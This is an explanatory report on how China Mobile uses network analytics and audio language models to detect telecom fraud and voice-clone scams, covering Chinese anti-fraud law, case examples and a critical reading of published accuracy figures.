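# China Mobile's use of AI against telecom fraud and deepfake scams

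## What is telecom fraud in China, and what must China Mobile do about it?

China Mobile is a Chinese state-owned telephone company and the largest mobile carrier in the world by subscribers. A state-owned parent company holds 68.63% of its shares, according to its quarterly report, 中国移动's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). It had 1.014 billion mobile customers at the end of September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile adds 3 million mobile subscribers in Q3*. With that many customers, it often carries the calls and messages between a scammer and a victim. It uses machine learning to find scam calls and messages on its network, warn customers who are being scammed, and pass leads to the police.

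Telecom fraud is fraud committed at a distance, by phone, message or internet. Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), the anti-fraud law for short, defines "telecom and online fraud" as using telecom and network technologies to obtain property by deception, through remote or non-contact methods. This covers both a phone call from someone posing as a police officer and a fake investment site whose victims never receive a call, though a carrier can see far more of the call than of the site.

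### How a scam runs

Shanghai police divide a scam into the lead-in, the execution and the transfer of money, according to *伪装“车辆召回”诈骗刚露头，上海警方“金钟罩”同步拦截* (刁, 2026). The lead-in is the first contact. Zhu Lei, deputy director of the Criminal Investigation Bureau at the Ministry of Public Security, told reporters in June 2026 that scammers increasingly make contact through posts, comments and private messages on social, video, shopping and gaming platforms. These approaches account for 66% of cases, according to *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (Yang, 2026). Calls, texts and all other routes account for the rest.

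When the first contact is a call or a text, the carrier has metadata showing which number contacted which, when, for how long and from where, and it can block the call or message before it arrives. When the first contact is a comment under a video, the carrier transmits only data, which the platform has usually encrypted. The same is true of messages sent through Apple's iMessage, which travel over the internet rather than as ordinary texts. 刁 describes a batch of iMessages in Shanghai that posed as recall notices for cars with faulty airbags.

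Next the scammer wins the victim's trust, often after moving the conversation to a little-known chat app. Zhu said that scammers work from scripts and choose these apps to evade early-warning systems. Different gangs may handle different steps on different platforms, so that no single company sees the whole case. In *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (2026), Yang reported that Xie Shu, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, has described rings that find likely victims on one platform and sell them to other rings that carry out the fraud elsewhere.

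Some scammers also persuade the victim to install an app that shares the phone's screen and forwards its calls. They can then read bank details, passwords and verification codes, and take the money themselves. A carrier can block the website that the victim's phone must reach to download the app. Chinese authorities have blocked 8.16 million fraud-related domain names and websites since 2025, according to Yang's June report, and in 2025 they issued 41.05 million warnings about 27,000 suspect apps.

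The last step is the payment, which banks can see better than carriers can. Banks have tightened their controls, and scammers have responded by asking for cash, gold, phones or watches, which the victim posts or hands over. A carrier can't block these deliveries, so it can help only by warning the victim earlier.

Ten types of scam made up 85% of cases in the ministry's June 2026 briefing, according to *公安部：我国电诈案件发案已连续8个月同比下降* (李, 2026). The most common, at 25% of cases, is the fake-order rebate, in which people expect a commission for placing sham online orders but end up paying in their own money. Fake investments cause about 40% of all losses and most of the losses above a million yuan.

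### How large the problem is

The Ministry of Public Security counted more than 596,000 telecom fraud cases in 2017, with losses of 13.1 billion yuan, then about $1.9 billion (Ma, *China Mobile uses big data and AI to curb telecom fraud*, 2018). At the June 2026 briefing, the ministry said cases had fallen year on year for eight months in a row from October 2025, but reports of the briefing contain no comparable totals.

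It also reported that police solved 258,000 cases in 2025, about 40% fewer than the more than 441,000 that China Justice Observer gives for 2021. Fraud may have declined, or police may have solved a smaller share of cases. Nobody outside the ministry can tell which without the number of cases filed. Neither figure is comparable with the 596,000 for 2017, which counted cases whether or not police solved them.

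Provincial police have released more detail, though mostly in percentages. In Heilongjiang, in the north-east, cases filed fell by 22% in 2026 up to early November and losses by 14%, according to 蔡 and 翟, *新闻发布｜连续5年下降！打防并举守好群众钱袋子* (2026). In Guizhou, in the south-west, cases filed fell by 32% and losses by 41% from January to October, according to 陈, *贵州新闻联播丨【贵州发布】今年1至10月全省电信网络诈骗损失金额同比下降40.70%* (2026). The decline is probably real, since several police forces report it independently of the national briefing. Its causes are less clear, because police also raided scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia over the same period, and about 58,000 suspects have been transferred to China since 2025.

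The largest official figures measure enforcement effort. Authorities intercepted 3.6 billion scam calls and 3.3 billion scam texts, and stopped or froze payments of 217.07 billion yuan. Yang's June report dates these totals "since 2025", but Yang's February article gave the same totals for 2025 alone, so they probably cover only that year. The 217.07 billion yuan is about 16 times the losses of 2017, but it counts suspected fraud funds that banks held back and doesn't measure how much victims lost.

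### Disguised numbers and cloned voices

Many of the gangs work from abroad, and a foreign number would put victims on their guard. To call from a local Chinese number instead, they can use a GoIP device, a box that holds SIM cards and is placed somewhere in China. The scammer's call reaches the box over the internet, and the box dials the victim through the mobile network on one of its cards. The number the victim sees is genuine, whereas in spoofing the caller falsifies it. A filter that looks for false numbers at the international gateway will miss a GoIP call, because the call enters the mobile network inside the country.

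Overseas fraud groups need someone in China to supply phone cards. Yang's February article describes a man surnamed Wang who set up a shell media company to buy the cards and charged an overseas group 1,000 yuan an hour for his services. He had earned more than 20,000 yuan when police arrested him.

The same article lists AI deepfakes among the fraud groups' tools. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that imitates a real person. Voice cloning software makes audio deepfakes by using a sample of someone's voice to produce new speech that sounds like them. China's Ministry of State Security (国家安全部) wrote in a public notice of 22 July 2026, *注意！“耳听”可能真的“为虚*, that mainstream commercial services had cut the shortest sample they need from tens of minutes to between 3 and 5 seconds. A voice message, a clip from a short video or a brief answer on the phone would be enough. The ministry warned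 that scammers collect samples from a victim's relatives and friends, then invent a car crash or an illness to ask for money.

The ministry added that ordinary people, without any prompting, recognise high-quality synthetic speech less than 50% of the time. It cited research without naming it, so the figure should be treated with some caution. If listeners had to sort an even mix of real and synthetic clips, a score below 50% would be worse than guessing. If nobody had told them to expect fakes, the test was closer to a real phone call, and a low score is less surprising. The 3 to 5 seconds is the shortest sample a service will accept, and a longer one may well give a better copy.

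It is unclear how often scammers in China use cloned voices. The ministry gave no number of cases, and the police list of ten common types sorts scams by their story, not their tools. A cloned voice would help in two of these stories, the false official and the false boss or acquaintance. A carrier can look for the traces a GoIP device leaves in the network, such as many cards dialling from one place, but it cannot identify a cloned voice from call metadata because cloning changes only the sound of the call.

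### What the law requires of a carrier

Some of the carriers' duties are older than the anti-fraud law. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013) already covered real-name registration of phone users. In a joint notice on telecom fraud, *关于防范和打击电信网络诈骗犯罪的通告* (2016), six government bodies told carriers to bring registration to 100% by the end of the year. When Li Ning of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission presented the draft law in October 2021, he argued that the existing rules were scattered and that the telecom, finance and internet industries still had weak points (李, 2022, *关于《中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法（草案）》的说明*). The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the law on 2 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 December.

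Article 6 makes carriers responsible for controlling fraud risk in their own business. They must set up internal controls and assess new services for fraud risk. The articles that follow are more specific, and most concern SIM cards.

- Article 9: carriers must register every phone user's real identity, and must hold their sales agents to the same rule.
- Article 10: nobody may take out more phone cards than state rules allow, and a carrier may investigate or refuse an abnormal application. The law itself sets no number. Under the 2016 notice, a user who already has five active cards with one carrier cannot get a sixth there.
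- Article 11: when a carrier identifies a card as abnormal and possibly involved in fraud, it must check the user's identity again, with stricter checks for higher risks. If the user fails the check or ignores it, the carrier may limit or suspend the card.
- Article 12: carriers must assess the buyers of Internet of Things cards, the SIM cards that go into meters, trackers and other machines, and must restrict what each card can do. This is no small task for China Mobile, which had 1.497 billion such connections in September 2026 according to its customer figures, 中国移动's *2026年第三季度客户数据公告* (2026).
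- Article 13: carriers must block calls with spoofed numbers and trace where they came from. For calls from abroad they must show the true country or region.
- Article 14: nobody may make, sell or use equipment for inserting phone cards in bulk, or equipment that changes the calling number or feeds internet calls into the phone network without permission. GoIP devices fall under this ban when scammers use them. Carriers must detect such equipment, cut it off and report it to the police and the regulator.

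Carriers also have duties beyond phone calls. They must help watch for scam apps that spread outside the app stores (Article 23), take reasonable care that fraudsters do not rent their lines and servers (Article 25), and warn customers about new kinds of scam (Article 30). Article 34 requires the police, together with the regulators, to organise carriers, banks and internet companies to build a system that alerts and dissuades likely victims. This is the legal basis for China Mobile sending the police the phone numbers of people who may be in the middle of a scam.

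The law leaves the choice of technology open. No article mentions artificial intelligence, cloned voices or deepfakes, and none sets a level of accuracy or requires carriers to listen to calls. Carriers can meet most of their duties under the law with subscriber records, call metadata and equipment checks. Under Article 32, the state supports carriers in developing tools to monitor, identify and block suspected fraud, and people whose service a carrier restricts are entitled to reasons and an appeal.

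Under Article 39 the regulator can fine a carrier for failures such as neglecting real-name registration, the monitoring of cards or the blocking of spoofed numbers. The fine is between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan in minor cases and up to 5 million yuan in serious ones. Articles 41 and 43 set fines on the same scale for other failures, such as refusing to help an investigation. These sums are tiny for China Mobile, whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 780.3 billion yuan. The largest fine equals about two and a half minutes of that revenue. The other sanctions are more serious. The regulator can suspend a line of business or revoke a licence, and it can fine the responsible managers personally, up to 200,000 yuan each. Under Article 46 a carrier that breaks the law and so causes someone a loss is also liable for damages.

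The two most important ministries here are the Ministry of Public Security, whose police lead the work against telecom fraud, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises the carriers. The industry ministry and its provincial bureaus also license the carriers. Under the licensing rules, *电信业务经营许可管理办法*, a company must be at least 51% state-owned to get a licence for basic telecom services. The state therefore both owns and inspects China Mobile, and outsiders have little means of knowing how strict the inspections are. Zhang Zheng, an official at the industry ministry, said at a briefing in June 2026 that it had inspected companies' compliance since 2025 and held those that fell short to account. Yang's report of the briefing does not name those companies.

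A draft cybercrime law from January 2026, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), may add to China Mobile's duties. It would again put the Ministry of Public Security in the lead and would require telecom, finance and internet companies to meet mandatory national standards.

### Police products

The police have their own anti-fraud software, which is easy to confuse with China Mobile's. The National Anti-Fraud Center phone app is a police product. So is "national anti-fraud AI", a newer app that came out in September 2026. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau developed it under the ministry's guidance, according to China Daily's *China launches AI-powered app to combat telecom and online fraud* (2026). Users describe a suspicious situation, and the app uses large language models to assess the risk, name the likely type of scam and show similar cases. People had used it more than 9.6 million times by late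 November.

Police officers also use the app. A man in Shanghai, whom 刁 calls Mr Zhu, had fallen for someone he met online and would not tell the police who came to his door what had happened. They used the app to show him similar cases until he admitted posting the scammer a new phone worth 15,000 yuan. The police then had the courier company recall the parcel.

An app of this kind works only if someone is suspicious enough to open it. A carrier's system runs in the network without any action by the customer, so it can also reach people who don't suspect a scam.

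The two are harder to separate in the statistics. Shanghai's police say that a city-wide system they built with the communications regulator blocks 106,000 scam calls and more than 2.4 million scam texts a day. The national total of 3.6 billion calls is also a joint figure, from the two ministries. Neither the Shanghai figures nor the national total is broken down by carrier, so China Mobile's part has to be judged from what the company itself has published.

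## How does China Mobile find scam calls, messages and likely victims, and with what results?

China Mobile finds scammers mainly by how a phone number is used on its network, and finds victims by what their phones do during a scam. Its public accounts of these systems mention many of the signals, as do the police, but leave out the design of the models and nearly all error rates.

### From signal to response

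A scammer's number tends to make many calls, each to a different stranger, whereas most people ring the same few numbers repeatedly. A line that makes 200 calls in a day to 198 different numbers has a very high "spread". Existing risk models measure both call frequency and spread, according to the Chinese security company 360's *2023年度中国手机安全状况报告* (2024). Zhejiang's police also treat many lines opened at once and a card in use far from its usual place as warning signs, according to 翁's *96110来电请接听！一句反诈提醒背后，浙江为群众守住了133.6亿元* (2026).

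China Mobile's branch in Quanzhou, Fujian province, screens its existing numbers for unusual call frequency, roaming, several numbers under one identity document, and cheap plans. It described the method in *源头管控+社区联防双管齐下* (2026). The numbers it linked to fraud often shared an identity document, moved between regions and showed little activity, so screening only for heavy use would miss some of them.

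None of these signals proves fraud. Couriers also call dozens of strangers a day, and many honest people have cheap plans, so a model has to weigh the signals together. Engineers generally train such a model on phone numbers that police have tied to fraud and on ordinary numbers, until it can distinguish the two. The model then gives each number a risk score, and the carrier decides how high a score must be before it acts. A lower threshold catches more scammers but also flags more legitimate users. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of scams that the system catches. A carrier can raise either one by letting the other fall, so outsiders need both figures to judge how well the system works.

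Likely victims show different signs, such as receiving a call from a suspect number and then visiting a known scam site. Encryption usually hides the page's contents but not which site the phone connects to.

The response depends on the risk. In Quanzhou, the owner of a high-risk number first gets a text asking them to confirm their identity in person. The branch suspends the line if it can't reach the owner or the owner refuses. Customers can also choose protection for their own phones. The branch in Putian, also in Fujian, promotes tools that block numbers that call very often, alerts for unknown callers, warnings about suspect texts, and television pop-ups, according to its *情暖重阳护银龄 反诈护航守平安* (2026).

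One of China Mobile's simplest defences, a block on all overseas calls and texts, does not use an AI model. The company began offering it to customers in several provinces in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Mobile sets up overseas call, SMS blocking service*. Shop staff in Guizhou still recommend it to people with no contacts abroad (郭, 2026, *看不见的防线，看得见的守护*). The block does not stop calls made through GoIP devices, because those calls come from Chinese numbers.

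China Mobile keeps a nationwide database of those devices, and in 2024 it shared 80 detection models across the company, according to its *Sustainability Report 2024*. It reported giving police 1.1961 million leads, which helped them seize 26,900 devices, close 12,200 sites and arrest 18,100 suspects. These are among the firmer results the company has published because police physically hold the seized devices, though the count is the company's own.

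The number of leads is a poor measure because the branches can't all be counting the same thing. The national figures work out at about 98 leads for every site closed. Putian reported just over 100 leads and 10 sites for 2026 up to October. Xiamen reported 17 leads and 10 sites for August alone, according to 实况网's *厦门移动积极探索反诈治理新路径* (2026).

Scammers also adapt, and 360 warned that newer, simpler GoIP set-ups were getting past checks on frequency and spread. Scammers could, for example, divide the calls among many SIM cards so that no single card looks busy.

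### Filtering messages

Text messages are easier to check than calls because a filter can scan their words, links and images before delivery. Much of the work concerns the special gateways that businesses use to send texts in bulk, which scammers can misuse. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, China Mobile took action against 783 main sending platforms and 38,000 sub-platforms in 2025, and messages that broke its content rules then fell by more than 60%. In 2024 the company blocked 2.54 billion WAP Push messages, an old format that can deliver a web link straight to a phone. That year it also introduced an image-recognition model, which it credited with stopping 137,600 image-based fraud attempts.

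A scammer can sometimes get past a text filter by changing a single character. A woman in Ningbo, Zhejiang, received a text that appeared to come from the short-video app Douyin and warned of an 1,800 yuan membership fee. The scammer had written the second character of the word for "member" in its traditional form, 員, instead of the simplified 员. She called the number in the text and lost more than 136,000 yuan, according to 邹 and 王 (2026), in *收到一条短信后，宁波女子回拨电话被骗13万元！*. Police told the reporters that scammers often use wrong or traditional characters to avoid screening. A filter could defeat this trick by converting every character to its simplified form before screening the text. The article doesn't name her carrier, so the failure may not have been China Mobile's.

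China Mobile blocked 22.34 billion spam messages in 2024 and 21.32 billion in 2025. The fall of about 5% could mean that spammers sent less or that the filter missed more. Most of this spam probably isn't fraud, because the national total of intercepted scam texts across all carriers is 3.3 billion, less than a sixth of the spam China Mobile alone blocked in 2025.

### From Tiandun to the Yunnan platform

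In August 2018, China Mobile's Zhejiang branch began using Tiandun ("Sky Shield"), an early machine-learning system that learned from fraud cases the police supplied. Ma reported that it blocked suspect calls and texts and warned customers who seemed vulnerable. When a customer appeared to be in the middle of a scam, it passed their number to the police, who contacted them.

The company said that 80% of these tips about victims were accurate, which implies that one in five was wrong. The figure doesn't measure how many victims the system missed. Ma's article appeared on 13 September, so the figure covers six weeks at most.

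A separate platform blocked repeated automated calls by adding a spoken verification code, which the dialling machines of the time couldn't handle. By August 2018 it had stopped about 1.2 billion nuisance calls to 1.05 million users, an average of more than 1,100 per user. A caller using a modern speech model could probably pass this test.

By 2021 Zhejiang's telecom regulator had its own provincial system. It sorted leads into 16 types of scam and sent them to the police, who then called the people at risk, according to 李 and 章 (2021). Since then, at least two systems in the province have done similar work, which makes it harder to tell which one protected a given person.

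China Mobile's newer trusted-account risk control platform warns customers directly. Qiu Junyang, who runs the company's Smart Certification Center, described it in March 2026. When a caller's behaviour looks suspicious, the network sends a query to the cloud, where a model scores the risk within milliseconds. The platform then triggers an alert in the China Mobile Security Assistant on the customer's phone. In *The silent battle for data security*, Qiu (2026) said a woman in Harbin saw an alert while a fake customer service agent was pressing her to download an app, and she hung up. Qiu added that the platform never reads the content of calls. An alert can reach victims while they are still talking to the scammer, much sooner than a police officer could. But Qiu gave one success story and no figures, and people who see too many false alerts may learn to ignore them.

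China Mobile has used Yunnan, on the border with Myanmar, as a testing ground. In 2024 it put 8.38 million high-risk numbers there under a system of "red and yellow cards" and shut down 1.3 million. In September 2025 it set up an anti-fraud base with the provincial government's anti-fraud office and the telecom regulator. The base's platform uses a China Mobile large model and Xihe, the company's name for a core anti-fraud technology. *云南移动以创新实践织密全民反诈防护网* (吉 and 管, 2026), a text from the company's Yunnan branch, credits the platform with a 7.5% gain in precision. It doesn't give a starting point or specify whether the gain is in percentage points, so a start of 80% could mean a result of either 87.5% or 86%. It also doesn't explain what Xihe does or how much of the gain came from the large model.

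The platform also places automated warning calls, and 66.7% of these now get through. The third that fail matter a great deal because a person being scammed is often on the phone with the scammer.

The Xihe name also appears on a consumer service, Xihe Guardian, which combines fraud warnings with insurance. China Mobile published unusually specific results for its anti-fraud services in Jiangxi province, including a "risk identification rate" of more than 95% and a warning time of 30 seconds. It did not define the rate. If the rate means recall, the share of scams that the system catches, the system could still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 calls in a million are scams. A system that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The real proportions may be quite different,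 but outsiders cannot tell how reliable a warning is without a false-alarm rate.

### Diting and the Ningbo case

China Mobile exhibited Diting (谛听), the newest of these systems to be shown publicly, at the World Internet Conference expo in Wuzhen, Zhejiang, in 2026. The fullest account is 财讯网's *智防反诈，谛听护航，中国移动乌镇峰会亮出AI反诈硬核成果* (2026), an unsigned news-portal article that reads like the company's own publicity. Diting flags likely victims and identifies suspect numbers. The article describes browsing and other behaviour on the network but does not mention call audio, although Diting's name means "listen closely".

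The main example is another case in Ningbo. A caller posing as customer service for a short-video platform told a Ms Chen that she had opened a paid membership by mistake. Unless she cancelled it, the caller said, the charges would continue and her credit record would suffer. The caller then talked her through a series of steps:

1. She turned off her phone's protections.
2. She added a stranger on the messaging app QQ.
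3. She opened a phishing link hosted abroad.
4. She shared her screen and set up call forwarding.

The scammer could now see her bank details and the verification codes texted to her. Diting matched this sequence to a known fraud pattern and raised a top-level alert. Police went to her home and stopped the transfer, with more than 1.03 million yuan still in the account.

The account doesn't list the signals behind the alert, but a carrier could have seen several of these steps. It has records of the call and the connection to the foreign site, and call forwarding is normally a setting in its own network. It would not normally see the QQ messages or the shared screen. Each step alone can have an innocent explanation, so the sequence probably triggered the alert.

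From there the carrier depended on the police, because it can't stop a bank transfer and a victim may not answer a warning call. On 18 November 2026 a police station in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, received an alert about a Mr Jin just as a scammer rang him. Staff called him several times but couldn't get through. Zhang Jiamin, whose job at the station is to talk people out of scams, went to his home and found him sharing his screen, with more than 130,000 yuan still in his account. *反诈形势依然严峻 每天都有不少人接到诈骗电话* (邱 and 施, 2026) reports that Zhang ended the sharing and had the anti-fraud centre cut the phone off from the network. Persuasion can take far longer than detection, and Zhang's longest attempt to talk someone out of a scam took more than six hours.

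The police also send information back to the carrier. In Yunnan, the two share data at the provincial, prefectural and county levels, and the platform receives the results of police operations. This could improve the models, because police visits show whether alerts were right. The Yunnan branch reported 17,000 valid leads to the police in 2025 but did not say how many resulted in an arrest or a rescue.

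In Zhejiang, 13,800 people do this work, and they made 2.19 million visits in 2026 up to the start of December. The provincial police estimate that this work prevented 10.9 billion yuan in losses. That estimate depends on how much each person visited would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe.

Some alerts also come too late. The Ningbo woman who received the text with the altered character had already made two transfers when the police called.

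It is often unclear whose system raised the alarm. In July 2026 a man in Jiaxing, also in Zhejiang, took a call from a fake customer service agent about an unwanted membership, much as Ms Chen had. Police found his line busy, went to his home and saved 1.54 million yuan. *识破客服虚假扣费骗局 民警紧急上门守护老人钱袋子* (周 and 吴, 2026) credits a local police monitoring system and does not mention China Mobile. That system may well use data from carriers, and other systems may have detected some of the cases that China Mobile credits to Diting.

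### Has fraud fallen because of these systems?

Where Diting supports the police, fraud cases were down 20.39% year on year and losses 30.36% as of September 2026, according to 财讯网. Fraud also fell almost everywhere else, which makes these figures less impressive. Nationally, cases fell by 15.6% in the first half of 2026, according to *公安部：上半年刑事案件同比下降16.5%，电诈发案连续9个月同比下降* (袁, 2026). In Jiangsu, which borders Zhejiang, they fell by more than a third, according to *前8个月全省电诈立案数同比降36.1%* (胡, 2026).

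| Area | Period in 2026 | Change in cases | Change in losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas that Diting supports | to September | −20.39% | −30.36% | 财讯网 |
| All of Zhejiang | to about 1 December | −14.33% | −24.71% | 翁 |
| Jiangsu | January to August | −36.1% | −47.8% | 胡 |
| Guizhou | January to October | −32% | −41% | 陈 |
| Heilongjiang | to early November | −22% | −14% | 蔡 and 翟 |
| All of China | January to June | −15.6% | no figure | 袁 |

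Zhejiang is the fairest comparison because Diting is a Zhejiang system. The areas Diting supports did about six percentage points better than the province on both measures. If they are all in Zhejiang, the provincial average includes them, so the gap with the rest of the province is wider. This is mild evidence in Diting's favour, but the periods don't match and 财讯网 doesn't name the areas. Police units that adopt a new tool early may also be more active in other ways, or may have joined after an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. Jiangsu's police, who have their own platform and AI agents, reported much larger falls than Diting's areas.

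Diting now serves eight police units and has helped stop at least 15 frauds of a million yuan or more, or about two per unit, though 财讯网 does not give the period. Police in the island city of Zhoushan, Zhejiang, alone stopped five such frauds in roughly the first ten months of 2025 (舟山警察, 2025), so Diting's total is plausible but not remarkable.

Another figure for Diting, reported by 财讯网, is an average month-on-month fall of more than 32% in phone numbers involved in cases. This is hard to take literally, because a fall of that size every month would leave less than a tenth of the numbers after six months, while cases fell by only a fifth. The figure may mean something else or cover only a month or two.

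The largest totals are even weaker measures of harm. Guizhou's branch sent 160 million warning texts during one campaign month, but that count doesn't measure whether anyone avoided a scam. In Jiangxi the company counted more than 34.47 million intercepted "risk incidents" and more than 80 million yuan in potential losses recovered. That is about 2.3 yuan per incident, so the great majority were probably minor or would have caused no loss.

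The best evidence that the carriers' work matters comes from Zhejiang's police, not from China Mobile. They reported, without giving dates, that the share of fraud cases linked to scam calls and texts had dropped from 15.6% to 5%. If that happened over the same year as the 14.33% fall in all cases, calls and texts would account for about 11 of those 14 percentage points. Blocking by all the carriers may have caused much of that drop, but the scammers' move to online platforms would also lower the share. Blocking may have prompted part of that move, though scammers who switch to private messages can still find victims. Zhang told the Hangzhou reporters that dozens of people in that one precinct still get a scam call every day.

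## Can its AI recognise a scam by listening, or detect a cloned voice or face?

China Mobile's researchers have trained AI models that recognise many scams by listening to the call, although they tested the models mostly on artificial speech. They did not train these models to detect cloned voices. That is a separate task, because a scammer can read a script in their own voice, and a cloned voice can say things that would be innocent coming from the real person.

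### Learning from artificial calls

Most systems that analyse what callers say transcribe the speech and give the text to a language model. Transcription introduces errors and leaves out tone and pauses. An audio language model takes the sound itself as input and answers in text. *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training one to recognise fraud. It contains 28,511 pairs of audio and text, about 48% of them scam calls. The researchers all worked at China Mobile Internet Company, a China Mobile subsidiary.

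Real recordings would expose the people on them, so the researchers made their conversations in three other ways:

- They transcribed real calls, both scams and honest ones, removed identifying details and had software read the transcripts aloud in new voices.
- A language model wrote imitations of these transcripts, keeping the patterns and changing the details.
- Two language models played a scammer and the person called, while a third kept the conversation on course and could end it.

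The researchers added the role-playing because their real scam calls were too similar. The invented conversations use more varied language, but scammers may never use some of it.

A speech program called ChatTTS voiced every conversation. The researchers gave the speakers random voices and strengthened emotions such as urgency and authority in the scam calls. A model could therefore score well by detecting this added emphasis, which a real scammer may avoid.

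The model identifies the setting of a call (such as food delivery or customer service), whether the call is a scam, and the type of fraud. The seven types include investment, lottery and kidnapping fraud, but the fake-order rebate, the most common scam in China, has no category of its own.

For the second task, Ma and colleagues reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Qwen2-Audio, an openly available audio model, scored 58.51 before they trained it on the dataset and 84.78 afterwards. Among the general models of early 2025, GPT-4o scored 50.00 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 59.61 from the audio, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.25 from transcripts. Much stronger general models have since replaced all three, so a specialised model might not outscore general models on the same task today.

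Listening may have contributed less to this gain than reasoning did. A version trained only on transcripts scored 71.27, and one trained on audio without written reasoning scored 69.32. The model scored 84.78 only when it was trained on audio and also learned to reason step by step before answering. The researchers don't specify whether the transcript version reasoned too. If it didn't, using audio instead of transcripts didn't by itself improve the fraud score.

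DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning used to train the new model, and it also graded the reasoning of every model in the comparison. It gave its own reasoning the highest mark, 9.94 out of 15, against 6.44 for the new model. These marks partly measure how closely a model's reasoning resembles DeepSeek-R1's, so they are weak evidence of quality. The F1 scores don't have this problem because they are based only on whether each verdict was right or wrong.

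The most useful test is in the paper's appendix, where the researchers tried the trained model on real calls. It caught 93.00% of the scams, but only 67.98% of the calls it flagged were scams. The paper doesn't give the proportion of scams among these calls, but the reported accuracy of 73.69% implies about 52%. Out of 1,000 such calls, the model would have caught 482 of the 518 scams and wrongly flagged 227 of the 482 honest calls, a false-alarm rate of 47%. This estimate is rough, since the untrained model's results on the same test imply a scam share nearer 57%, which would make the false-alarm rate higher.

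Ma and colleagues list other weaknesses. The dataset has only 140 examples of identity theft, which the model still struggles to recognise. The dataset is also mainly in Mandarin, so the model may do worse on calls with the many older people in China who speak a regional dialect on the phone.

### Deciding during the call

A model that needs the whole recording can't warn anyone in time. *SAFE-QAQ*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at China Mobile Internet Company, China's Northeastern University and two other universities, addresses this. The researchers started with the model trained on TeleAntiFraud-28k and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favour those that score well.

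For each call, the model writes nine answers. A fixed rule gives an answer five points for being correct and one for following the required format. The training program then subtracts the nine answers' average score from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. If three answers are correct and all nine follow the format, the correct ones score 6 and the others 1, which become about +1.41 and −0.71. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the three correct ones. If all nine are correct, the adjusted scores are all zero and the model learns almost nothing from that call. The resulting model, SAFE-RL, reached a fraud F1 of 90.20.

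Next the researchers shortened the model's reasoning, since long reasoning delays a warning. They had the model write 16 answers per call, then trained it on the shortest correct answer for each call. Then they repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty for reasoning longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the resulting version, SAFE-LS, the average length fell from 206 tokens to 104, and the typical time per answer fell from 1.24 seconds to 0.92.

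Finally, they cut the recordings into turns of conversation and trained the model to judge how far the call had gone. The model may withhold a verdict in the first half, should try to give one in the second half and must give one at the end. It earns as many points for recognising the stage of the call as for getting the answer right. The final version, SAFE-Real, used an average of 8.98 seconds of audio to reach a verdict, while the others used the full 48.31 seconds.

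| Model | Audio heard, on average | F1, scam or not | F1, type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, untrained | 48.31 s | 58.51 | 20.48 |
| Trained on TeleAntiFraud-28k | 48.31 s | 84.78 | 82.91 |
| SAFE-RL | 48.31 s | 90.20 | 87.25 |
| SAFE-LS | 48.31 s | 89.61 | 88.23 |
| SAFE-Real | 8.98 s | 88.93 | 77.56 |

SAFE-Real recognises scams almost as well as SAFE-RL from less than a fifth of the audio, but it is much worse at identifying the type of scam. This tradeoff suits live warnings, because a victim needs to hang up whatever the type.

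Nine seconds would probably not be enough on a real phone line. The scammer who called Ms Chen in Ningbo began much as a genuine customer service agent might. The scams in the dataset may be unusually easy to recognise early, because of their wording or the added emotion. All the scores in the table come from that dataset, and *SAFE-QAQ* includes no accuracy figures for real calls.

### False alarms at 70,000 calls a day

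The system already screens more than 70,000 calls a day, according to *SAFE-QAQ*. These calls go through intermediate-number services, which connect two people, such as a ride-hailing driver and a passenger, through a temporary number so that neither sees the other's real one. The businesses that use these services authorise the analysis, and the model does some of the checking that staff would otherwise do.

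This is a very small part of China Mobile's traffic, about one call a day for every 14,500 mobile customers. False alarms are probably a bigger obstacle to expansion than computing power, because SAFE-LS processed 1.1 samples a second, a rate of about 95,000 a day, in the researchers' tests on Nvidia A100 chips.

The paper doesn't give the share of scams among the 70,000 calls, and that share makes an enormous difference. Assume, for illustration, a detector that is right about 90% of scams and 90% of honest calls:

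| Assumed share of scams | Scams caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 of 70 | 6,993 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 6,300 of 7,000 | 6,300 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 31,500 of 35,000 | 3,500 | 90% |

Every row uses the same detector, but its alarms are almost useless when scams are rare. About half the calls in the researchers' benchmark are scams, similar to the last row, so the benchmark makes a detector look far more reliable than it would be on ordinary calls.

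China Mobile could make scams a much larger share of the calls the audio model analyses by running it only on calls from numbers that its network systems already rate as high-risk. The model would then miss any scammer whose number looked normal.

### The June 2026 calling upgrade

Ordinary customers can also get a warning based on what a caller says. On 15 June 2026 China Mobile announced a phone call upgrade that includes "AI anti-fraud", live captions and high-definition video. The upgrade is free and customers can turn its functions on or off, according to *免费！中国移动宣布对传统通话重大升级* (快科技, 2026). It has reached provinces at different times, and how well it works depends on the phone and the network.

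The company claimed in its press release, *From China Mobile's Call Upgrade to the Commercial Launch* (PR Newswire, 2026), that the function "intercepts high-risk calls in real time". *上海移动通话服务焕新升级* (运营商财经网, 2026) gives a more modest description of the service in Shanghai. The system warns customers about calls from abroad and shows a message on the screen during a call if it recognises typical scam talk, but the customer still has to hang up.

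The system must process the conversation to recognise scam talk, whereas Qiu said the trusted-account platform never reads the content of calls. The Shanghai article says captions stay on the phone and disappear when the call ends, but it doesn't say the same of the anti-fraud function or explain where the analysis takes place. None of these accounts includes test results or an error rate.

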